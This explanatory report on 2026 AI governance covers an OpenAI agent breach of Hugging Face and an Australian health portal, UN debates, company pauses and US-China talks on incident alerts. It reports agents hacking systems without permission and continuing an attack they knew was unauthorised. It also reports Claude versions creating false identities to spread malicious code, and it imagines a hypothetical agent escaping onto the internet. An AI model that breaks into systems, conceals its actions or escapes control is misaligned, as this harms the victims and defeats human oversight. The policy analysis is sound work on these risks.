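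Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but it found no sign of changes to its public models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

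OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Members of the US Congress sent questions, and two other developers disclosed incidents of their own, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has long ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, thinks a catastrophe could follow within one to ten years. In the July breach, agents did outside a laboratory what researchers had mostly seen in experiments, but the breach is not enough evidence for a forecast that precise.

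### The Australian health data portal

On 23 September Australia's prime minister, who was in New York for the Assembly, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) lists the disclosure among the events that shaped the week's debate. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the breach happened in June, before the one at Hugging Face, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

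The delay mattered more to diplomats than the damage. An American company's agent had entered another state's computers, and no international agreement required the company to tell that state promptly. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe AI had only encouraged channels for reporting incidents.

### What the UN Panel concluded

On 21 September, the day before the leaders' speeches began, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the Hugging Face breach. According to its summary, the brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, wider research and an investigation led by METR.

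In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, explained the main argument, which is that loss of control requires a system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory, and that misaligned goals had been observed on other occasions too. The International AI Safety Report had named similar conditions in February.

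The Panel gave no probability or date for catastrophic harm. Its members did not predict severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. They could responsibly conclude little more about the likelihood, because one well-documented breach proves that agents can act this way, but not how often they will or how much worse it could get. The members also concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do.

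They offered two explanations of the breach. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with the models. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. If so, better security would help only until agents could plan around it. The press release's summary, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", is much more dramatic than the findings on probability.

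In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject this emphasis. They argue that the Panel treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery that needs a technical solution, and neglected an existing remedy, corporate liability. They also ask why the members chose this incident, and AI agents, for their first brief.

OpenAI's own account strongly supports these critics. The company had switched off safeguards, had not run its monitoring and had failed to follow up a warning for weeks. It later found that, in the same test, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But holding companies liable would not explain why agents that had described the attack as unauthorised continued it, or show how to train models that would not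 commit such breaches. The two approaches are compatible, and the Panel did mention the neglect of cybersecurity, though as the lesser concern.

The members made no recommendations because their mandate bars them from doing so. They reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and pointed out that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a strong practical argument for sharing reports across borders. Australia, for example, could not have warned anyone about an intrusion in June because it did not know about it.

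Some members also wanted to calm the public debate. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. At the launch, Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

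### What Altman and Amodei asked for

People who wanted to slow AI development that summer supported different measures. Under a pause, developers would temporarily stop training some or all new models. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. Pacing would let development continue, but no faster than safeguards could keep up. A halt to one capability would end work on a dangerous ability, such as recursive self-improvement, while other research continued.

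Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast on 28 July that his company might need to pace AI development, Forkast reports. In August OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, the work of making models do what people intend (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

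OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. The company used the time to strengthen its security and moved staff to safety work. It now requires monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. According to an estimate in TechSpot, this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their answers.

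Forkast calls this the first time a frontier developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety. A risk threshold triggered the halt, as companies had promised in Seoul, but until then that promise had existed mostly in written policies. OpenAI had itself set the threshold, judged when Astra reached it and decided when to resume. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to play a larger role. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he proposed giving them the legal power to block or deter dangerous releases and requiring tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control. Nobody in Washington was seriously considering anything so strict. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that by September both he and Altman had called for slower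 development and for the United States and China to discuss safeguards.

Amodei had earlier dismissed slowing down in democracies alone. He argued that if every company in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian governments would keep going, and that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement on them. By that reasoning, he could support a substantial slowdown only if China took part and others could verify that it had.

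### The doubt about companies that warn while racing

Both companies kept building more powerful models while they asked for a slower pace, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Warnings can be good for business, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. Axios predicted both accusations when Amodei published his proposals in June.

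Critics questioned the timing of OpenAI's slowdown. TechSpot noted that the company had not said when it began or when normal work would resume, and asked how far the decision was influenced by a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders, who had drafted a bill to ban superintelligence. The slowdown came only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without a public embarrassment.

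In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause work at a given level of danger even if its rivals did not. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Some were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead.

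Anthropic had defended its course in August, before the statement appeared, when it published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would not need a pause if people followed the report's safeguards. Amodei's argument about authoritarian countries also applies to a company that stops alone.

This argument has some merit, because a slowdown by one company achieves little if the others carry on, and an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down without being willing to go first. But every competing company can use the same argument at any level of danger, and a promise to pause was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did. Without that promise, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgement that its safeguards are good enough.

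Amodei's request for binding law is better evidence of his sincerity than his warnings are, because a government with the power to block releases could block Anthropic's. The evidence is not conclusive, since the same law would burden his competitors. Motive matters less to governments than to investors, because the agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of what Altman hoped to gain by talking about it.

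### Guterres and "responsible pacing"

At a press conference on 16 September, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He noted that a growing number of the people who build AI were warning of its dangers. But he said that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

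OpenAI's pause in August fits much of that description. One company had stopped some of its work for a period it chose itself, its competitors had not joined in, and governments had no agreed way to check.

On 22 September Guterres opened the general debate with his last address to the Assembly as Secretary-General and called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre. He said AI was "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences" (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). He also asked governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and urged the leading AI countries to talk to each other more.

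Altman and Guterres both spoke of pacing but disagreed about who should set the pace. OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate. Guterres wanted governments to agree on when powerful systems need stronger measures. He did not say what the test would be, and without one a government could claim to be pacing AI at almost any speed. His speech put internationally coordinated pacing at step 2 of the scale (official speech). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to go further.

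### Trump's refusal

President Donald Trump, speaking the same day, said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. He added that his government would watch the technology closely and wanted to keep its lead safely and responsibly. ABC News reported that week that he was planning a new "AI Force" and still called fears about AI a "hoax".

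Those who want the United States to keep its lead argue that if American companies slow down, companies in China, the only country close behind, will use the time to catch up, and a rival may end up with the most powerful systems. This is a serious objection to a slowdown in one country, and Amodei shares it. It is a much weaker objection to an agreement that would also bind China and that each side could check. The main questions about such an agreement are whether checking is possible and whether China would keep its word.

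A lead in AI also does not protect a country from its own systems. American AI agents carried out that summer's breaches and attacked an American company and an American ally.

### France, Finland and the other speakers

France had changed its tone since the Paris summit. In New York President Macron said countries must be able to audit AI models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He also asked for closer cooperation in particularly sensitive areas, including defence, space and cybersecurity. But he wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models, and said France intended to compete to build frontier AI. With more frontier developers, any agreement on pacing would have to include more companies and governments.

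President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls too, according to Aguirre. The day before, Finland and Norway had led a group of states in declaring that AI must remain under human control. A government can, however, insist that people be able to stop an AI system without taking a view on how quickly companies should build the next one.

Other leaders worried more about who would benefit from AI. President Lula of Brazil accused a few technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Panel. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea warned that AI would deepen inequality unless governments prepared for it, and promised a global AI hub to apply it to problems such as climate change, health and food security.

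The clearest call to halt one capability came from outside government. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to stop developing the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also wanted companies to need a licence both before they develop a system and before they release it, and executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm.

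| Speaker | Position on speed | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Pacing, with a temporary pause in part of OpenAI's training | The company, in OpenAI's own case |
| Amodei | Slower development, with power to block dangerous releases | Governments, including talks with China |
| Guterres | Pacing | Governments together, with independent oversight |
| Aguirre | A halt to recursive self-improvement and other dangerous capabilities | Each country, by law |
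| Macron | None of these; independent audits | States and regions |
| Stubb | None specified; stronger controls | Governments |
| Trump | No slowdown | The United States |

### What 128 speeches can show

Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, said as he closed the debate on 28 September that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a reprint of the UN's news report, lists 194 speakers in total. About two-thirds of them mentioned AI, more than mentioned climate change or human rights.

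The increase from five to 128 is good evidence of growing attention to AI. Delegations have little time at the podium and choose their subjects carefully, and the increase is far too large to be a counting error. However, 2022 is a low baseline, because that year's debate took place two months before ChatGPT came out, when few governments had any reason to discuss AI. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the increase is due to the breaches of 2026. A count from September 2025 would be a better test of that.

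The count of mentions gives almost no information about support for any proposal. Trump's rejection of international control and Macron's request for audits each count as one mention. A leader who devoted half a speech to loss of control counts the same as one who listed AI among a dozen global challenges. Rahman described a mixture of concerns about control, accountability and fair access. A country that wants cheaper computing power may have no opinion on pacing AI development, or may oppose it.

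Just over twenty governments signed the declaration on human control that Finland and Norway led that week. Signatures are a stricter measure than speeches, because a government has to accept particular wording. Some of the hundred or so other governments that talked about AI may agree with the declaration, but we can't tell from their speeches. Neither the United States nor any other country has to change its policy because many governments talked about AI.

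## The Security Council and the United States' case against global governance, 2023 to 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day after President Trump rejected international control of AI at the General Assembly, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for common international standards. The Council had discussed AI several times since July 2023. But this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

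### How the subject narrowed

A different member chairs the Council each month and can choose the theme of its main event. Four governments used their month to hold a meeting on AI.

| Date | Convened by | Briefers | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI and international security in general |
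| 19 December 2024 | United States | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford | AI and international security in general |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford | Military AI, cyberattacks, disinformation and unequal access |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Loss of control and misuse of frontier AI |

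Council members have also met informally. In December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised a session on AI, hate speech and disinformation, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Security Council Report, a nonprofit that follows the Council.

The early meetings did not treat frontier AI as a separate danger. LeCun, one of the briefers in December 2024, was well known for doubting that AI threatens human survival. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired that meeting. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States for its "international leadership" in AI governance.

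During the three-hour debate in 2025, Guterres asked for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and many governments talked about drones and targeting. Choi wanted researchers to build smaller models that learn from less data, so that more countries could develop their own. Bengio warned about loss of control and said that agreements between countries that distrust each other would need new verification technology (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

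The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concluded from the debate that the Council needed a narrower focus if it was to continue working on AI. Members disagreed about whether it should continue. Poland's president thought the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict, and Slovenia suggested regular briefings, but Russia said such work would duplicate that of other UN bodies. On 31 December 2025 only four of the 15 members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and security, described in the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

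### Why France thought the Council should act

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the 2026 briefing. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). The UN Charter makes the Council responsible for international peace and security, so on this view its responsibility covers civilian products that help people build weapons.

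Barrot gave another reason a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that AI models had acted outside the limits their designers had set and were therefore a real threat. Besides the Hugging Face breach, he cited versions of Anthropic's Claude that entered a company's systems without permission and created false identities to try to spread malicious code. He thought it would be naive to assume that governments knew about every incident.

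The argument about weapons has better precedents. In 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to make it illegal for terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council has also treated non-military dangers as threats to peace, such as the Ebola epidemic in 2014. An accident during a company's tests is harder to bring within the Council's remit unless it harms another country. The Australian government disclosed that same day that an OpenAI agent had entered its health data portal, which helped France's case.

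### What the company heads requested

All four briefers wanted common standards and some form of incident disclosure but differed on the details. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

| Briefer | Tests and standards | Incident disclosure |
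|---|---|---|
| Altman | Common ways to measure capabilities, assess risks and keep human oversight | Fast, accurate reports; secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and experts |
| Amodei | Global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and ways for states to verify commitments | Notification of incidents that matter to global security |
| Delangue | Stronger global standards for monitoring AI | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces |
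| Bengio | Proof of safety to independent experts | A common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism |

An agent trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent did. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted developers to share complete traces so that others could learn how an attack worked. A trace would tell investigators far more than a company's summary, but it can also contain trade secrets or reveal an unfixed weakness to criminals. Altman's secure channels would reduce that danger by limiting who sees the details, though outside researchers might then see very little. Amodei's version would produce the fewest reports, and somebody would have to decide which incidents matter to global security. A company making that decision itself could leave out incidents that embarrass it.

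Delangue also warned about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed wider use of open-source AI as a remedy. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it would benefit, but Bengio and Altman share his concern about concentration.

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Stanciuc (2026) treats this ban as Amodei's main request in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its member states to develop such weapons by any means, so a new ban would add little unless it also placed duties on AI companies. It might still be a realistic place to start, because Trump himself told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead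 an effort to enforce that convention with the help of an AI verification system.

Altman said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Taken literally, this standard would stop OpenAI's own work, because nobody can show that a frontier model's risk is zero or even below 0.1%. He and Amodei both promised to slow down when necessary. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

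### What a licence would require

In his address, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio asked for frontier AI to be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to convince outside experts, rather than judge for themselves, that each system was "safe to train and safe to deploy". His two tests imply separate decisions on training and deployment, but he did not propose detailed licence conditions or name an authority to issue the licences.

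A developer would need permission before starting a training run. A regulator would presumably ask how much computing power the developer planned to use, what abilities it expected the model to gain, how it would isolate and monitor the model, and what results would make it stop the run. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so rules that apply only to finished products would have applied too late to prevent the attack.

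Before release, the developer would have to make its case again, this time with evidence from the trained model about what it can do, how well its safeguards withstand attack and whether it obeys instructions. After release, the developer would have to monitor the system and report all security incidents. Nuclear regulators have long used similar stages, with one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Bengio also wanted developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to charge careless companies more.

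The comparison with nuclear power also shows the main difficulty, which is that developers often discover what a frontier model can do only after training it, whereas engineers can calculate in advance how a reactor will behave under stress. Existing tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability in a model. As with red lines, a demand for strict proof of safety would in effect ban frontier training. A regulator that instead accepted the developer's best estimate might have approved the tests that led to the July breach. Insurance has limits too, since no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Bengio fears.

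Bengio's support for licensing was his own opinion, but a diplomat could easily have mistaken it for advice from the UN Panel, which he co-chairs and which is not allowed to recommend policies.

### China, Britain and Russia

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) describes China's position as a call for shared global governance. China's answer to France was friendlier than the American one, but supporting governance in general commits China to little. None of the four briefers came from a Chinese developer, so nobody had to explain to the Council how a Chinese company tests its models.

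Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted governments to make sure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and to prepare better for accidents. He said people would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. A year earlier, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, had told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience". Britain had since begun to put more responsibility on developers.

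Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said each state should decide on the controls itself. He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. His view of who should make the rules is close to the American position.

### The American argument

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States in both September debates. In 2025 he said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarises his reasons, which go beyond protecting American companies.

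One reason is sovereignty, since the administration thinks a country's AI policy should come from its own government, which answers to its own citizens. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took the speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy. Kratsios also expected the spread of AI to raise productivity and speed up science, and warned that broad overregulation would stifle that progress. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress.

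His most interesting argument was that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that governments will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". A global regulator would need to know who is training large models and be able to stop them. Authoritarian states would have a say in such a body, and people who disliked its decisions could not move to a country with different rules. If one country regulates badly, others can do better and show that its rules were a mistake, but that is much harder when everyone has the same rules.

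The administration's alternative is national policy and voluntary partnerships. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity in Washington and urged free-market economies to work together, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He wanted each country to contribute to new technology rather than try to build all of it at home.

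Kratsios still held this position after the summer's breaches. He told the Council in September 2026 that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The second remark leaves room for dialogue, and the United States took part in the meeting.

### Replies to the American argument

Much of what the briefers requested would not create a central authority. In civil aviation, national authorities investigate accidents under common international standards, and the United States has worked within that system for decades. Countries could report AI incidents in the same way, and national regulators could issue Bengio's licences. Kratsios's warning about centralised control applies to a world regulator, but much less to a shared definition of an incident.

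Sovereignty is also a reason for international rules. The breach in Australia showed that a country's laws alone cannot protect it from foreign AI systems if the risky work takes place abroad.

Leaving AI unregulated can concentrate power as well. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked in 2025 for a global framework to limit the consequences of "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But licensing could make this problem worse by favouring large companies. In Paris, Vice-President Vance had made the same argument about regulation. Altman said standards should not lock in established firms, but did not explain how to prevent this.

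The American argument is stronger on innovation. Drug licensing keeps dangerous medicines off the market but also delays good ones, and patients die in the meantime. Strict licensing of frontier AI would do similar harm by delaying useful systems. However, Kratsios did not compare that harm with the danger from AI, and dismissing existential risk as an ideology does not show that the risk is small. The breaches of 2026 make it harder to dismiss loss of control as an ideological worry, though they do not prove that AI could end humanity.

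*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Chinese President Xi Jinping's. The United States sounded unusual in New York, but it was less isolated on global governance than on safety, since Russia also wanted each country to set its own rules.

### Why no resolution followed

France had called a briefing and did not put a draft resolution to a vote. A binding resolution would have needed nine votes and no veto, and after Kratsios's speech the United States seemed almost certain to vote against global controls. Even a formal statement by the Council's president requires all 15 members to agree.

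Members can still meet, because the agenda is a procedural matter that nobody can veto. The Council has therefore discussed AI repeatedly despite Russia's doubts. Resolutions, however, can be vetoed. In December 2021 twelve members voted for a resolution on climate change and security, and Russia vetoed it. A vetoed text still fails, but since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after every veto, so a member that blocks a text has to expect public criticism.

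The veto would also weaken a resolution that passed. If the Council required states to supervise frontier developers and the United States or China failed to do so, either country could veto the Council's response, so the rule would be easiest to enforce in countries that have no frontier developers.

Barrot called the meeting the first step in a long and, in his view, irreversible effort to regulate AI internationally. France cannot guarantee that the effort will continue, because it presides over the Council only about every 15 months and other presidents may choose other themes. Slovenia suggested regular briefings, which would at least keep ambassadors informed without requiring anyone to agree to a new rule.

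The Council could take a more ambitious role, with Resolution 1540 as a precedent. The United States proposed that resolution, and all five permanent members already wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The Council turned their shared interest into a duty for every state, although some governments objected that 15 countries were making law for everyone else. It could create similar duties on incident reporting or AI-assisted biological weapons, but only after the United States and China agreed on the substance.

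## May to December 2026: the United States and China discuss warnings of AI incidents

On 24 September 2026, the day after the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI, President Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House. Their governments had agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents by the time Xi landed in Beijing two days later. The two countries had held talks on AI once before, under President Joe Biden, which produced little.

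### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi agreed on formal AI talks in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the results as modest. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's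 risks.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so the Lima statement added China's agreement.

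The Lima statement is narrow. An AI system could still analyse the radar data used to warn a president that an attack is under way, and a president with ten minutes to decide may have little other information.

The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump took office in January 2025. According to the Asia Society, the State Department post that had helped lead them also disappeared. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested.

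### From Beijing to Washington

Officials told the same newspaper that Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds hidden flaws in software, had alarmed both governments and changed Washington's mind. Such a model could be used to attack hospitals and power grids in both countries, whoever built it. The two sides privately discussed setting up an emergency channel before Trump's summit in Beijing in May 2026, and agreed there to start talks on AI.

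In July, former American officials argued that the talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China could learn the same about the United States, so both delegations have a reason to say little.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side when the talks began in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected them to settle only basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media said only that the two men had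 discussed issues "relating to AI", Sedensky (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Bessent*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

Both governments had recently dismissed warnings about AI. Trump had called fears of an existential threat a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States stay ahead, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted as the Washington summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The two governments then published what they had agreed in separate statements.

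### What the governments announced, and what was working

Both statements provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's statement calls the technology AI, while the White House's calls it "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term. The difference could matter if negotiators draft detailed rules, because a channel for superintelligence, as researchers use the word, would not cover an agent like those that broke into Hugging Face.

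The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The statement also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, which is separate from the AI channel.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing models. China's public summary did not list these subjects, so they are best read as the American agenda.

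Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for an hour, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed on something more specific, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent also described it more narrowly, as applying to "major" military operations. It is also unclear how much involvement is required, since even an officer who takes three seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI system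 is involved. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

| Subject | What officials announced | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments confirmed it | Officials met in September; no date for the November exchange as of 17 November |
| Incident channel | Both governments agreed to establish it | In development in mid-November, with no public threshold, staffing or procedure |
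| Sharing of testing methods | American officials described it | Planned |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent described it | No public explanation of how it would work |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump mentioned them | No definition |

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, describes the planned exchange as a technical dialogue, so the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen did not replace it. The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

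Mutual notification had reached step 3 on the five-step scale, because two governments had written it into matching texts, but it was not in operation, which is step 5.

### What an alert channel needs

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, drew a comparison with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow, but argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for sending an alert and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to the summary of his argument in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

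Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the launch and impact areas. Missile launches were an easier subject for warnings than AI accidents are, because it was clear what counted as a launch and the government giving notice had planned it. A government may be among the last to learn of an AI accident it has to report.

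Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent. The agent escapes onto the internet and enters the computers that schedule cranes at the Chinese port of Ningbo, where it looks for more computing power. It has not damaged anything. The port's engineers know only that an intruder has come in from the United States.

The governments need to have agreed beforehand on a definition of a reportable incident that covers this one. A definition based on damage would exclude it, because the cranes still work, but one based on behaviour, such as an agent entering foreign systems without a person's instruction, would include it. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each country's own models, which is clear enough in this case but not for models that anyone can download. If a gang in a third country attacked an American hospital with a Chinese open-weight model, China might say that it was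 not responsible for reporting the incident. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the two sides need to address.

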